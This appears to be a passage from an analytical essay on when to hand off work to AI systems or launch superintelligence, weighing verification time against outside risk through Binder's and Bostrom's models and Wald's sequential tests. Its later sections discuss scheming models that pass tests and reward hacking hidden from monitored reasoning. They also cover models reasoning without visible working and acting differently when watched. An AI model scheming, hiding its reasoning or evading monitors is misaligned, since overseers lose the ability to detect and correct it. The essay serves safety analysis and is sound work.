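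One of them asked what a developer should do when it catches its AI scheming. If the developer trains away the signs it found, the AI may stop scheming or may only get better at hiding it. The signs disappear in both cases, so the developer can't easily tell whether it has made progress. The proposal's author agreed that this makes the work difficult, but thought that experiments could still help. For example, a developer could train against one detection method and use another to check whether the scheming had stopped.

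Another commenter preferred not to train against the detector. When the detector finds scheming, the developer should discard the model and train a new one by a different method, using the detector only to judge the result. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back data in this way, because a model adapts much less to a test used only to choose between training methods than to one it is trained against. A third commenter replied that detectors for scheming are weak compared with ordinary test data. If the developer tries enough methods, it may still choose a model whose scheming the detector misses.

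Discarding models is safer, but each new one takes time, which is hard to fit into a lead of a few months. Greenblatt expects testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months and its AIs are rapidly improving. Testing depends on human judgement, which AIs can't easily speed up until they are nearly ready for a handoff. The tests also have to predict how AIs will behave in projects that are too large or too dangerous to try even once.

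Suppose that schemers no test will catch account for 20 points of the 30% starting risk, and that checking lowers only the other 10. With a six-month lead, the best checking time falls from 2.2 months to 1.1, and the total risk rises from 21% to 31%. With a three-month lead, the company shouldn't check at all. As with slow safety progress in Binder's model, handing over work early doesn't mean that the AI is safe. The company would do better to look for something that works against schemers it can't detect, such as stronger oversight or a weaker model. The roadmap's most promising suggestion is to make sure people can monitor the AI's reasoning, so that any covert planning leaves a trace.

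A company could also save time by accepting more risk from scheming. Control takes a lot of resources, so the company might abandon it before Min-H, hope that its still fairly weak AIs aren't scheming, and put the saved resources into making the handoff go well. Greenblatt and Larsen think this could be worth it if early scheming is unlikely and the company would otherwise have very little time. But any schemers at that stage could corrupt the models that later take over.

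### When the company doesn't follow the plan

All of this assumes a leader willing to give up part of its advantage for safety. The diagram's author thinks it very plausible that no such company will be in front. In an example from the Redwood Research essay, a company's leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. They could then ignore AIs that advised them to slow down, or order the AIs to proceed as fast as possible. In that case, handing off early to trustworthy AIs would achieve much less.

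Even for a responsible company, the case for weaker models would fail if larger ones schemed less. Much bad behaviour seems to come from carelessly designed training tasks and wrong labels. A larger model that learned from far fewer examples could avoid some of this by training on a small set of high-quality tasks that people could grade carefully. The diagram's author raises this possibility but still thinks scheming probably increases with scale. If it doesn't, the company has less reason to stop at Min-H and should put more of its lead into training.

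The threat of theft favours an earlier handoff, since a rival that steals a powerful model could erase much of the lead. It is harder to say how the risk of a company's own leaders using the AIs to seize power should affect the timing, because better strategic reasoning would help with both safety work and a coup. Oversight offers little protection against this, because the people in charge of it could change the rules.

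The company might also never hand off. If people check all the work, their checking limits how much the AIs achieve, so improving the AIs' judgement does little to lower the outside risk, though it could still make scheming more dangerous. A similar problem arises if the company trains until a fixed handoff date, because better judgement no longer lets the company stop at a weaker model.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to increase capabilities too quickly but hand off too late. Training a more powerful model looks like ordinary business, while deferring to an AI sounds frightening, so a company might keep training stronger models and put off preparing for a handoff. It might also deny that it was deferring to its AIs, and so avoid having to show that they were trustworthy enough. Greenblatt would welcome the extra time if a company delayed the handoff while capabilities stood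 still, but delaying is dangerous while the models keep getting stronger.

In that case a handoff may happen without anyone choosing it, as people become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing. Greenblatt and Larsen think a deliberate handoff would be safer. If the company in the worked example spends three of its six months on training and two on checking, the AIs have one month left to work. These stronger AIs lower the outside risk twice as fast as AIs at Min-H, but their starting risk of scheming is 50%. The total risk is 47%, compared with 21% if the company stops at Min-H and divides its six months well. The diagram's author doubts that it is wise to choose a strategy with calculations like these, but the expectation that companies will scale too fast and hand off too late doesn't depend on them.

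## Bostrom's launch-date model and the effect of discounting

Binder's model leaves out the people who die while the developer waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes them by counting the years people live before and after superintelligence arrives, and looks for the launch date that is best for people alive now. The best date depends partly on how much a distant year of life is worth compared with a near one.

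Bostrom calls this way of valuing outcomes "person-affecting" because it counts only the interests of existing people. An "impersonal" valuation also counts the interests of possible future generations. Bostrom uses the person-affecting valuation in this paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

### Counting years of life

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left. A successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to 1,400 more years. Launching now at risk p therefore gives an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if p is below 97%.

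Choosing a date takes a little more. The death rate is m0 = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before a launch and m1 = 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year, after a successful one. The launch risk p(t) falls exponentially at rate r, as in Binder's model. If the launch happens at time t, the expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t))/m1.

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling the common factors gives

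rp + m1 = m0(1 − p).

The left side is the gain from waiting another year. The launch becomes safer, and people live a year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety work removes 5% of what remains each year, so that r = −ln(0.95), or 5.13%. The threshold is 0.0243/0.0763, or 32%, and the risk reaches it after 8.8 years. Launching then gives an expected life of 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting for the risk to fall to 5% would take 45 years. Two-thirds of the people now alive would be dead by then, and expected life would be about 460 years.

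A commenter on the paper objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but the formula doesn't support the second claim. Using a million years shortens the wait in this example only from 8.8 years to 8.2, because m1 is already tiny compared with m0. The figure matters much more if superintelligence does little for longevity. If a successful launch extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the best wait would be about 30 years, at a risk of 11%.

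The death rate before launch is a weaker assumption. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, a third of the model's 2.5%. People now alive will die faster as they age, so 2.5% may be a fair average over their lifetimes, but it overstates how many would die in the first few years of waiting. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, the best wait in the example would be 28 years. Since the rate rises, the best wait is probably between 9 and 28 years.

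The best date also differs from person to person. In the same example, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 15 years. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would move the date earlier.

Another commenter recalculated the table of undiscounted waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and found an error. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

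### Why discounting can delay or hasten a launch

Bostrom then adds a discount rate ρ, which reflects only impatience because the death rates already account for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives.

Mathematically, discounting adds ρ to both death rates. It cancels out in the difference between them but not in the denominator, so the threshold becomes

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r).

At a discount rate of ρ = 3%, the threshold in the example falls from 32% to 23%, and the best wait rises from about 9 years to about 15. Discounting favors waiting here, even though impatient people usually want things sooner, because most of the gain from a successful launch consists of years that are centuries away, and discounting makes those nearly worthless. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth the same as 32.6 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already have are worth 18.2. A successful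 launch is then worth 1.8 times what people have without it, compared with 35 times without discounting. An immediate launch beats never launching only if the risk is below 44%, down from 97% without discounting.

The effect can reverse if life after the launch is better as well as longer. If each later year is k times as good as a year now, the threshold is

p = [m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k]/(m0 + ρ + r).

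The table applies this to the same example, with the risk at launch in brackets.

| Discount rate, ρ | Later life no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 years (32%) | 8.5 years (32%) | 8.3 years (33%) |
| 1.5% | 12.3 years (27%) | 6.8 years (35%) | 3.4 years (42%) |
| 3% | 15.3 years (23%) | 5.7 years (37%) | 0.5 years (49%) |
| 5% | 18.6 years (19%) | 4.7 years (39%) | launch now (50%) |

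Discounting still reduces the value of the distant centuries, but it now also reduces the value of a better life for every year that people wait for it. The second effect is stronger when k is greater than 1 + (m0 − m1)/r. In the example this threshold is about 1.5, so life after the launch needs to be only 50% better for discounting to make an earlier date preferable. If safety work removed just 1% of the risk a year, life after the launch would have to be 3.4 times as good.

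Bostrom's own tables show the same reversal. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life is no better afterwards. If life is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Even an unlimited improvement in the quality of life doesn't always justify launching at once. As k grows, the threshold approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), which is Binder's rule with m0 + ρ as the background hazard. At a 3% discount rate the limit is 52%, so a developer facing a 60% risk should wait however large k is.

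With a constant discount rate, a developer who reruns the model every year doesn't keep postponing the launch. The threshold stays fixed while the risk falls, so after one year the remaining wait is one year shorter. A commenter on the paper had worried that the model would give the same wait each time, so the developer would never launch. Bostrom does say that hyperbolic discounting could cause endless delay. Hyperbolic discounters care much more about immediate costs than about slightly later ones, so they might plan to launch in three years and then, when the day came, decide to wait a little longer.

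### Risk aversion over years and over wealth

In the basic model, a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Most people probably don't value life this way. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The paper therefore gives x discounted, quality-adjusted years a value of x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more risk aversion. The main estimate, from health economics, is γ = 0.26.

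Risk aversion delays the launch, but not by much. In one case, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and life after launch is twice as good. Risk aversion then lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch from about 25% to 21%. At the highest level of risk aversion Bostrom tries (γ = 0.35), the wait is 9 years.

The effect is small partly because someone with γ = 0.26 is still fairly willing to gamble, and would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life. The estimates also come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is a large extrapolation.

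The optimal launch date also depends on the form of the function. If safety work removes only 1% of a 50% risk each year, the optimal wait is 4.4 years under the power function above, but zero under an exponential function that Bostrom calibrates to the same degree of risk aversion. The power function assigns an extremely high value to the very first stretch of life, so living a few more years before launching is worthwhile under it even when the risk is barely falling.

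Risk aversion has a much larger effect in the model from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in an economics journal in 2024). A planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner also tolerates far more risk if the AI lowers death rates.

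A simplified version shows why. Suppose consumption c grows at rate g while the AI runs, the yearly extinction risk is δ, and life at consumption c has value u(c). If the planner stops after T years, the expected value is e^(−δT) × u(c). Running the AI a little longer pays until

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Suppose it is 6 today, growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year. The planner should then stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, reaching that value takes 40 years, and the planner accepts a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, it takes 4.5 years, and the planner accepts a risk of about 4%.

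As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them, but they have more to lose by dying. An extra year of life, by contrast, gives them more time to enjoy what they have. A developer that wants to take a large risk for economic growth therefore has a weaker case than one that expects to save lives.

### Counting future generations

The results change far more if future generations count. The forum post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* takes the position of a total utilitarian planner, who adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. In earlier work from 2003, Bostrom took the impersonal view and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

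If the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, the planner's main concern is whether humanity survives. Deaths from old age hardly affect humanity's survival, so the relevant hazard is the extinction risk from other causes. At Binder's illustrative 0.1% a year, and without discounting, the threshold in the 50% example falls from 32% to 1.9%, the best wait rises from 9 years to 64, and the chance that humanity survives rises from 68% to 92%. But at Bostrom's death rate, four-fifths of the people alive today would die before the launch.

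This patience depends on not discounting. If the planner discounts at 3% a year, each year of delay reduces the value of the whole future by about 3%, much more than the 0.1% extinction risk does. The best wait falls from 64 years to 5.5, which is shorter than the undiscounted wait when only existing people count. Someone who cares about future generations but applies an ordinary discount rate may therefore want to launch sooner than someone who doesn't care about them.

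Many people fall between the two views. The commenter who found the error in the paper's table also asked what would happen if existing people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this sacrifice lengthens the wait given by the paper's formula from 8 months to 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Existing people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. In the 50% example, the same sacrifice lengthens the wait from 9 years to about 22. The person-affecting result is therefore sensitive to even a modest concern for later generations, which can delay launch by a decade or more.

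### The objection that the deals are abhorrent

In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected fraction of people who die. The commenter who proposed the 10% sacrifice used this to imagine someone who could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. In the simple now-or-never model, doing so is as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. For anyone who cares at all about future generations, it is better than the launch, because the survivors could have descendants. Yet most people would find it morally reprehensible, so the commenter concluded that they should reject the launch too.

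Bostrom replied that the 97% figure is only the level of risk up to which a launch raises life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and that it was never meant to show what risk is acceptable. The simple model ignores risk aversion and how gains and losses are distributed among people, and even the more elaborate models leave out much that matters. Bostrom added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were the same by some measure.

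That is a fair answer about the 97%, but the commenter also pointed out that the models with a choice of date accept large risks too, such as the 32% in the example above, and that the same comparison applies to them. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress helps less when a developer deliberately launches a system that it thinks has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

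Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom's framework measures people's well-being rather than their preferences, and that it leaves out their concern for future generations. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

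Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The comparison shows well that waiting has a downside too. But a patient normally chooses the operation and risks only their own life, while a developer would be choosing for everyone. In the discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view wasn't necessarily correct, and suggested that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He also writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. The launch dates are best read as answers to a narrow question about life expectancy.

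### What replaces mortality in a handoff

Ordinary deaths and discounting hardly matter over a few months. In the earlier handoff example, the initial risk was 40%, verification lowered it at a rate of 20% a month, and the outside hazard was 3% a month. The best wait was 5.6 months. Bostrom's death rate is about 0.2% a month. Even if each month of waiting delayed a cure for ageing by a month, adding these deaths to the outside hazard would bring the handoff forward by only nine days.

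A discount rate of 3% a year is 0.25% a month. If discounting makes it worse to postpone a much better future, it brings the handoff forward by about ten days. If it mainly reduces the value of distant years, as in Bostrom's model without a gain in quality, it delays the handoff by less than two days. Moving the date forward by a month would take a discount rate of about 9.5% a year. A developer that wants to hand off early can't justify it with ordinary impatience, and needs to show that the outside hazard is high or that verification has stopped helping.

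The outside hazard λ replaces the drop in mortality, m0 − m1. Bostrom expects that if death rates change suddenly around the time AI becomes very capable, they are more likely to rise than fall, because of new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a major war. These dangers affect the handoff decision only to the extent that the AIs could reduce them. Suppose the total hazard is 4% a month before the handoff and 1% while the AIs work on the problem. Then λ is 3%, and the developer should hand off once the risk falls to 13%, after 5.6 months. If the AIs could only lower the hazard to 3%, λ would be 1%, the threshold would be 4.8% and the best wait would be 10.6 months.

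The value of a future in which the AIs complete the alignment research replaces the 1,400 years. The exact value makes little difference, just as using a million years instead of 1,400 barely changed the launch date. If that future is worth vastly more than a few extra months of ordinary life, the threshold is almost the same as in Binder's model.

Whether future generations count still matters, because it affects which outcomes are catastrophes. A war or pandemic that killed a third of humanity would be a disaster for people alive now, but humanity might recover within a century or two. Suppose only 1 percentage point of a 3% monthly hazard comes from permanent catastrophes, and the rest is the share of people expected to die in wars and pandemics. A developer that considers only existing people should use λ = 3%, while one concerned mainly with the long-term future should use something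 closer to 1% and verify for about five months longer.

The two developers may also disagree about how bad a failed handoff would be. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If it took control but let people live out their lives, existing people would lose much less than if it killed them, though humanity might permanently lose its future. A developer that counts only people now alive therefore has another reason to accept a higher chance of AI takeover and hand off sooner.

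## Models in which tests decide the date

Binder's model and Bostrom's basic one both describe the benefit of waiting with a single number, the rate r at which the risk falls. A later part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* separates two benefits of safety work that r combines. Safety work can make a system less likely to cause a catastrophe, and it can help the developer learn how dangerous the system already is. Retraining a model to remove a hidden goal is an example of the first. An audit doesn't change how dangerous the model is, and is useful only because the developer can act on the result, by handing off sooner if the model passes or replacing it if it fails.

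Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that AI models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. A developer could then have systems that are good on average but be unable to tell a good one from a bad one.

A developer that expects to learn from tests needs a stopping rule, because a date fixed in advance would ignore the results. The developer might hand off after enough passes, start again after enough failures and otherwise keep testing. Deciding how many passes are enough is hard because a dangerous system can pass and a safe one can fail.

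### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked on this problem for factory inspection during the Second World War. An inspector who examines items one at a time doesn't need to decide in advance how many to examine, and can stop as soon as the results are clear enough.

Wald's method compares two hypotheses, which here are that the system has hidden goals and that it doesn't. Each test result adds a score to a running total:

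score = ln[P(result if hidden goals) / P(result if no hidden goals)].

The developer keeps testing until the total reaches one of two thresholds. It concludes that the system has hidden goals at the upper threshold and that the system has none at the lower one.

Suppose a system with hidden goals fails a certain test 10% of the time, and an honest system fails it 1% of the time by accident. A failure adds ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.30, to the log-odds that the system has hidden goals, and a pass adds ln(0.90/0.99), or −0.095. It therefore takes about 24 passes to cancel out one failure.

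The thresholds depend on the error rates the developer will tolerate. If α is the chance of rejecting an honest system and β is the chance of accepting one with hidden goals, the upper threshold is approximately ln[(1 − β)/α] and the lower one is ln[β/(1 − α)]. With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94. Two early failures are enough to reject the system, but accepting it takes 31 passes in a row. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Still, 31 monthly tests would take more than two and a half years.

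A developer should set the lower threshold by comparing the harm from handing research to a schemer with the harm from waiting for another result, and the upper one by comparing the harm from waiting with the loss from discarding an honest system. It has no reason to choose 5% in particular. The more harmful delay is, the closer together the thresholds should be, and the less evidence the developer needs before deciding. In a handoff, wrongly accepting a system is usually much worse than wrongly rejecting one, which favours demanding many passes and tolerating few failures. But an honest system tested monthly has an 11% chance of failing at least once in a year, so a developer that discarded every system at its first failure would lose about one honest system in nine.

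The developer can turn the total into a probability by starting it at the logarithm of the prior odds. A 20% prior chance of hidden goals means odds of 1 to 4, so the total starts at −1.39. One immediate failure raises the chance to 71%.

Wald's result assumes that test results are independent and that the system being tested stays the same. A developer that retrains its system every month breaks the second assumption, because passes by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one, even if the retraining made the system safer. In the extreme case, twelve clean months provide only one month of evidence about the current version.

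### Safety progress that comes in a burst

Bostrom's more elaborate models have two phases. Phase 1 lasts until a system capable of full artificial general intelligence exists, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before its launch. In Phase 1, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop methods that they hope will carry over. In Phase 2, they can probe the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

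The model divides the pause into four periods.

| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The first three and a half months remove almost a third of the risk, more than the following year does. Bostrom combines this schedule with a Phase 1 of 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, during which the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. He keeps the earlier assumptions about discounting, risk aversion and quality of life. The next table gives the best pause in four of the eight scenarios. The column headings show the risk at the start of Phase 1.

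| Phase 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; 5% a year in 2c | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years at 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 years at 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years at 10% | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Across all eight scenarios and seven starting risks, the best pause is above zero in 44 cases, and in 32 of those it ends exactly when one of the periods ends. This happens because the threshold in Binder's rule, λ/(λ + r), rises when r falls, so a sudden slowdown at the end of a period can lift the threshold above the current risk and make further waiting pointless. The recommended pauses therefore largely reflect the assumed lengths of the periods.

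In a handoff, the windfall would begin when the company first has AIs capable of taking over, and it would probably last weeks or months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from handing off starts at 40% and falls at a continuous rate of 50% a month for one month, 15% a month for the next four and 3% a month after that. Under Binder's rule, the company should hand off at the end of month five, at a risk of 13%, if the outside hazard is anywhere between about 0.5% and 2.3% a month. The company can therefore work with a rough estimate of the hazard, as long as it notices when its safety work slows down.

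A higher death rate can still shorten the best pause. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during Phase 2, the best pause in the scenario without a Phase 1 falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for a 20% risk, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years for an 80% risk.

Bostrom also lets the developer shorten Phase 1. With a 50% risk and a default Phase 1 of ten years at 5% a year, the best policy is to skip Phase 1 and then pause for 1.3 years, because a year with the real system removes more risk than a year without it. The paper calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Greenblatt and Larsen's plan, to train until the AIs are just capable enough for a handoff and then stop, follows the same pattern. Both plans depend on the windfall being real. If much of it comes from the system's own help with safety research, a scheming system could withhold or corrupt that help.

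### Bostrom's testing model

The schedule so far produces a fixed date. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then adds uncertainty and tests. The developer doesn't know the starting risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the risk along the same schedule, whatever its starting value. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20%, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

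After each test, the developer updates the probabilities of the seven levels by Bayes' rule. The developer multiplies each level's probability by one minus its current risk after a pass, or by the risk after a failure, and then rescales the results to add up to one. In a scenario with no Phase 1, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40% by the first test. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

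Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from a distant final date in steps of 0.05 years. At each step, and for each set of probabilities, he compares launching at once with waiting for another step. Under the resulting policy, the developer launches early after repeated passes and holds back after repeated failures. In the scenario with no Phase 1 and progress of 5% a year in period 2c, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1%, 2.7 years if it is 20%, 4.9 years if it is 50% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Even with a 1% system, the developer waits more than a year on average because it doesn't know the risk is that low. In the scenario with 20 years of progress at 10% a year, the average waits range from zero to 5.4 months.

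Bostrom measures how much the tests add by comparing this policy with the best single pause for a developer that starts with the same uncertainty but has no tests.

| Phase 1 | Yearly fall in risk in Phase 1 and 2c | Average wait: no tests → tests | Risk at launch: no tests → tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.90 → 5.05 years | 22.9% → 20.6% | 3.58% |
| None | 10% | 6.30 → 4.23 years | 15.4% → 16.9% | 2.95% |
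| 5 years | 5% | 1.30 → 3.23 years | 20.2% → 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.50 → 3.03 years | 15.1% → 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.30 → 2.05 years | 15.7% → 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.30 → 1.09 years | 9.1% → 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 years | 5% | 1.30 → 0.93 years | 9.4% → 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.30 → 0.25 years | 4.2% → 4.2% | 0.06% |

Tests lengthen the average wait in four scenarios and shorten it in the other four. In the second row, a developer without tests waits 6.3 years whatever system it has. With tests, it can launch the systems that keep passing much earlier, which cuts the average wait by two years but slightly increases the risk. In the third row, the developer without tests launches after 1.3 years, and tests help by letting it hold back the systems that fail.

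The paper's text and results are not quite consistent about when the seven levels apply. According to the text, the levels describe the risk when the real system first exists. But the risks at launch in the last six rows make sense only if the levels describe the risk at the start of Phase 1, since an average risk of 50% when the system first exists would still be far above 4.2% after four months. The first two rows have no Phase 1, so the inconsistency doesn't affect them.

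The gains are small, which Bostrom attributes partly to tests being infrequent and not very sensitive. In the first row's scenario, a test comes with each 20% fall in risk, at about 2, 7 and 20 months after the system exists, and then not again until year six. A company with a six-month lead would get one test, whereas a handoff needs tests on a timescale of days or weeks. Bostrom adds that tests might also guide later safety work, an effect the model leaves out.

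A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the most dangerous systems fail tests most often. This is reasonable when the danger comes from incompetence, but a competent schemer may be more dangerous precisely because it passes. If an honest system fails 1% of monthly tests by accident and a careful schemer never fails any, twelve clean months would raise the probability of scheming from 20% to 22%.

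### What twelve clean months are worth

Simpler numbers show how slowly good results accumulate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has hidden goals. Each month the developer runs a test that catches such a system 10% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The 10% is an assumption. After n clean months, the chance that the system has hidden goals is

0.2 × 0.9^n / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9^n).

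Now suppose that half of the systems with hidden goals can never be caught by any of these tests. The formula becomes

(0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9^n) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^n).

| Clean months | All can be caught | Half can never be caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| 6 | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 6.6% | 13.8% |
| 24 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 11.1% |

The figure in the right-hand column never falls below 11.1%, however long testing continues. Better tests of the same kind hardly help. If they caught 30% of the catchable systems each month instead of 10%, the figure would still be 11.2% after twelve clean months.

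Whether the developer should run the tests at all depends on what else could happen in the meantime. Suppose that handing off to an honest system succeeds and handing off to a schemer fails. If a test catches the system, the developer replaces it with a new one that has an 80% chance of being honest, and hands off to that without further tests. Handing off today then succeeds 80% of the time. Testing for a month first succeeds with probability

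(1 − λ) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8),

which is higher only if the outside hazard is below about 2% a month. At 1% a month and with every schemer catchable, the developer should run seven tests and hand off at a risk of 10.7%, which raises the overall chance of success from 80% to 82.6%. At 3% a month, it should hand off immediately. If the test caught 30% of schemers a month, however, two months of testing would be worthwhile even at 3%, and the chance of success would be 83.1%. Making half the schemers uncatchable halves the outside hazard at which the monthly test stops being worthwhile.

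This result depends on the replacement. If the developer had no other system and no better plan, catching a schemer would only exchange one failure for another. Bostrom similarly argues that the value of testing before a launch depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on what they find. A company that has promised its investors a launch date may gain nothing from even excellent tests.

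### The limit on clean records

Developers can run many more than twelve tests, but statistics also limits how much a long clean record can prove. If a system fails each trial with probability q, the probability that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − q)^n, or about e^(−qn). This drops to 5% when qn is about 3. So after n clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

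The limit is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. The approximation is rough for twelve trials, but twelve clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of one in five. These limits matter because AIs running a research programme would act far more often than anyone could test them. If they had 10,000 opportunities to do serious damage, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about ten failures.

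Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the developer builds its 3,000 trials from 30 scenarios, each with 100 small variations. If the system responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the limit is about 10%. If its responses are only partly correlated, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of variations per scenario and c is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 5%.

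Corrections of this kind don't help if the system behaves differently in tests than in real use. The limit then applies only to its behaviour in tests, where a schemer's failure rate may be zero.

### How informative current tests are

To use any of these models, a developer needs to know how often its tests would catch a system with hidden goals. Much of the recent evidence concerns monitoring, where people or other AIs check what a system does and often read the reasoning it writes before acting. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

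Written reasoning can expose covert planning, but Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that it may leave out what influenced the answer. Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a more troubling result, in which training made this evidence worse. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) also acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, so the penalty's effect on the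 reasoning probably caused the drop.

A developer that counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. In Wald's method, a clean reading should have counted for less as training went on. If hidden goals went unmentioned as often as these hacks did, one clean reading would lower the probability of hidden goals from 20% to 2.7% at the start of the run, but only to 8.3% at the end. Reward hacking is not scheming, and this was a single small run, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the result supports the advice not to train against a detector.

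Models are also becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the institute's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. Models sometimes acted differently when they were being monitored.

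These tests measured what models can do, mostly under explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. So the results don't show that current models are hiding anything. They suggest that a clean transcript is weaker evidence from a 2026 model than from a 2025 model, and that a developer shouldn't assume an old detection rate still holds. A later audit may also change the verdict on an older model.

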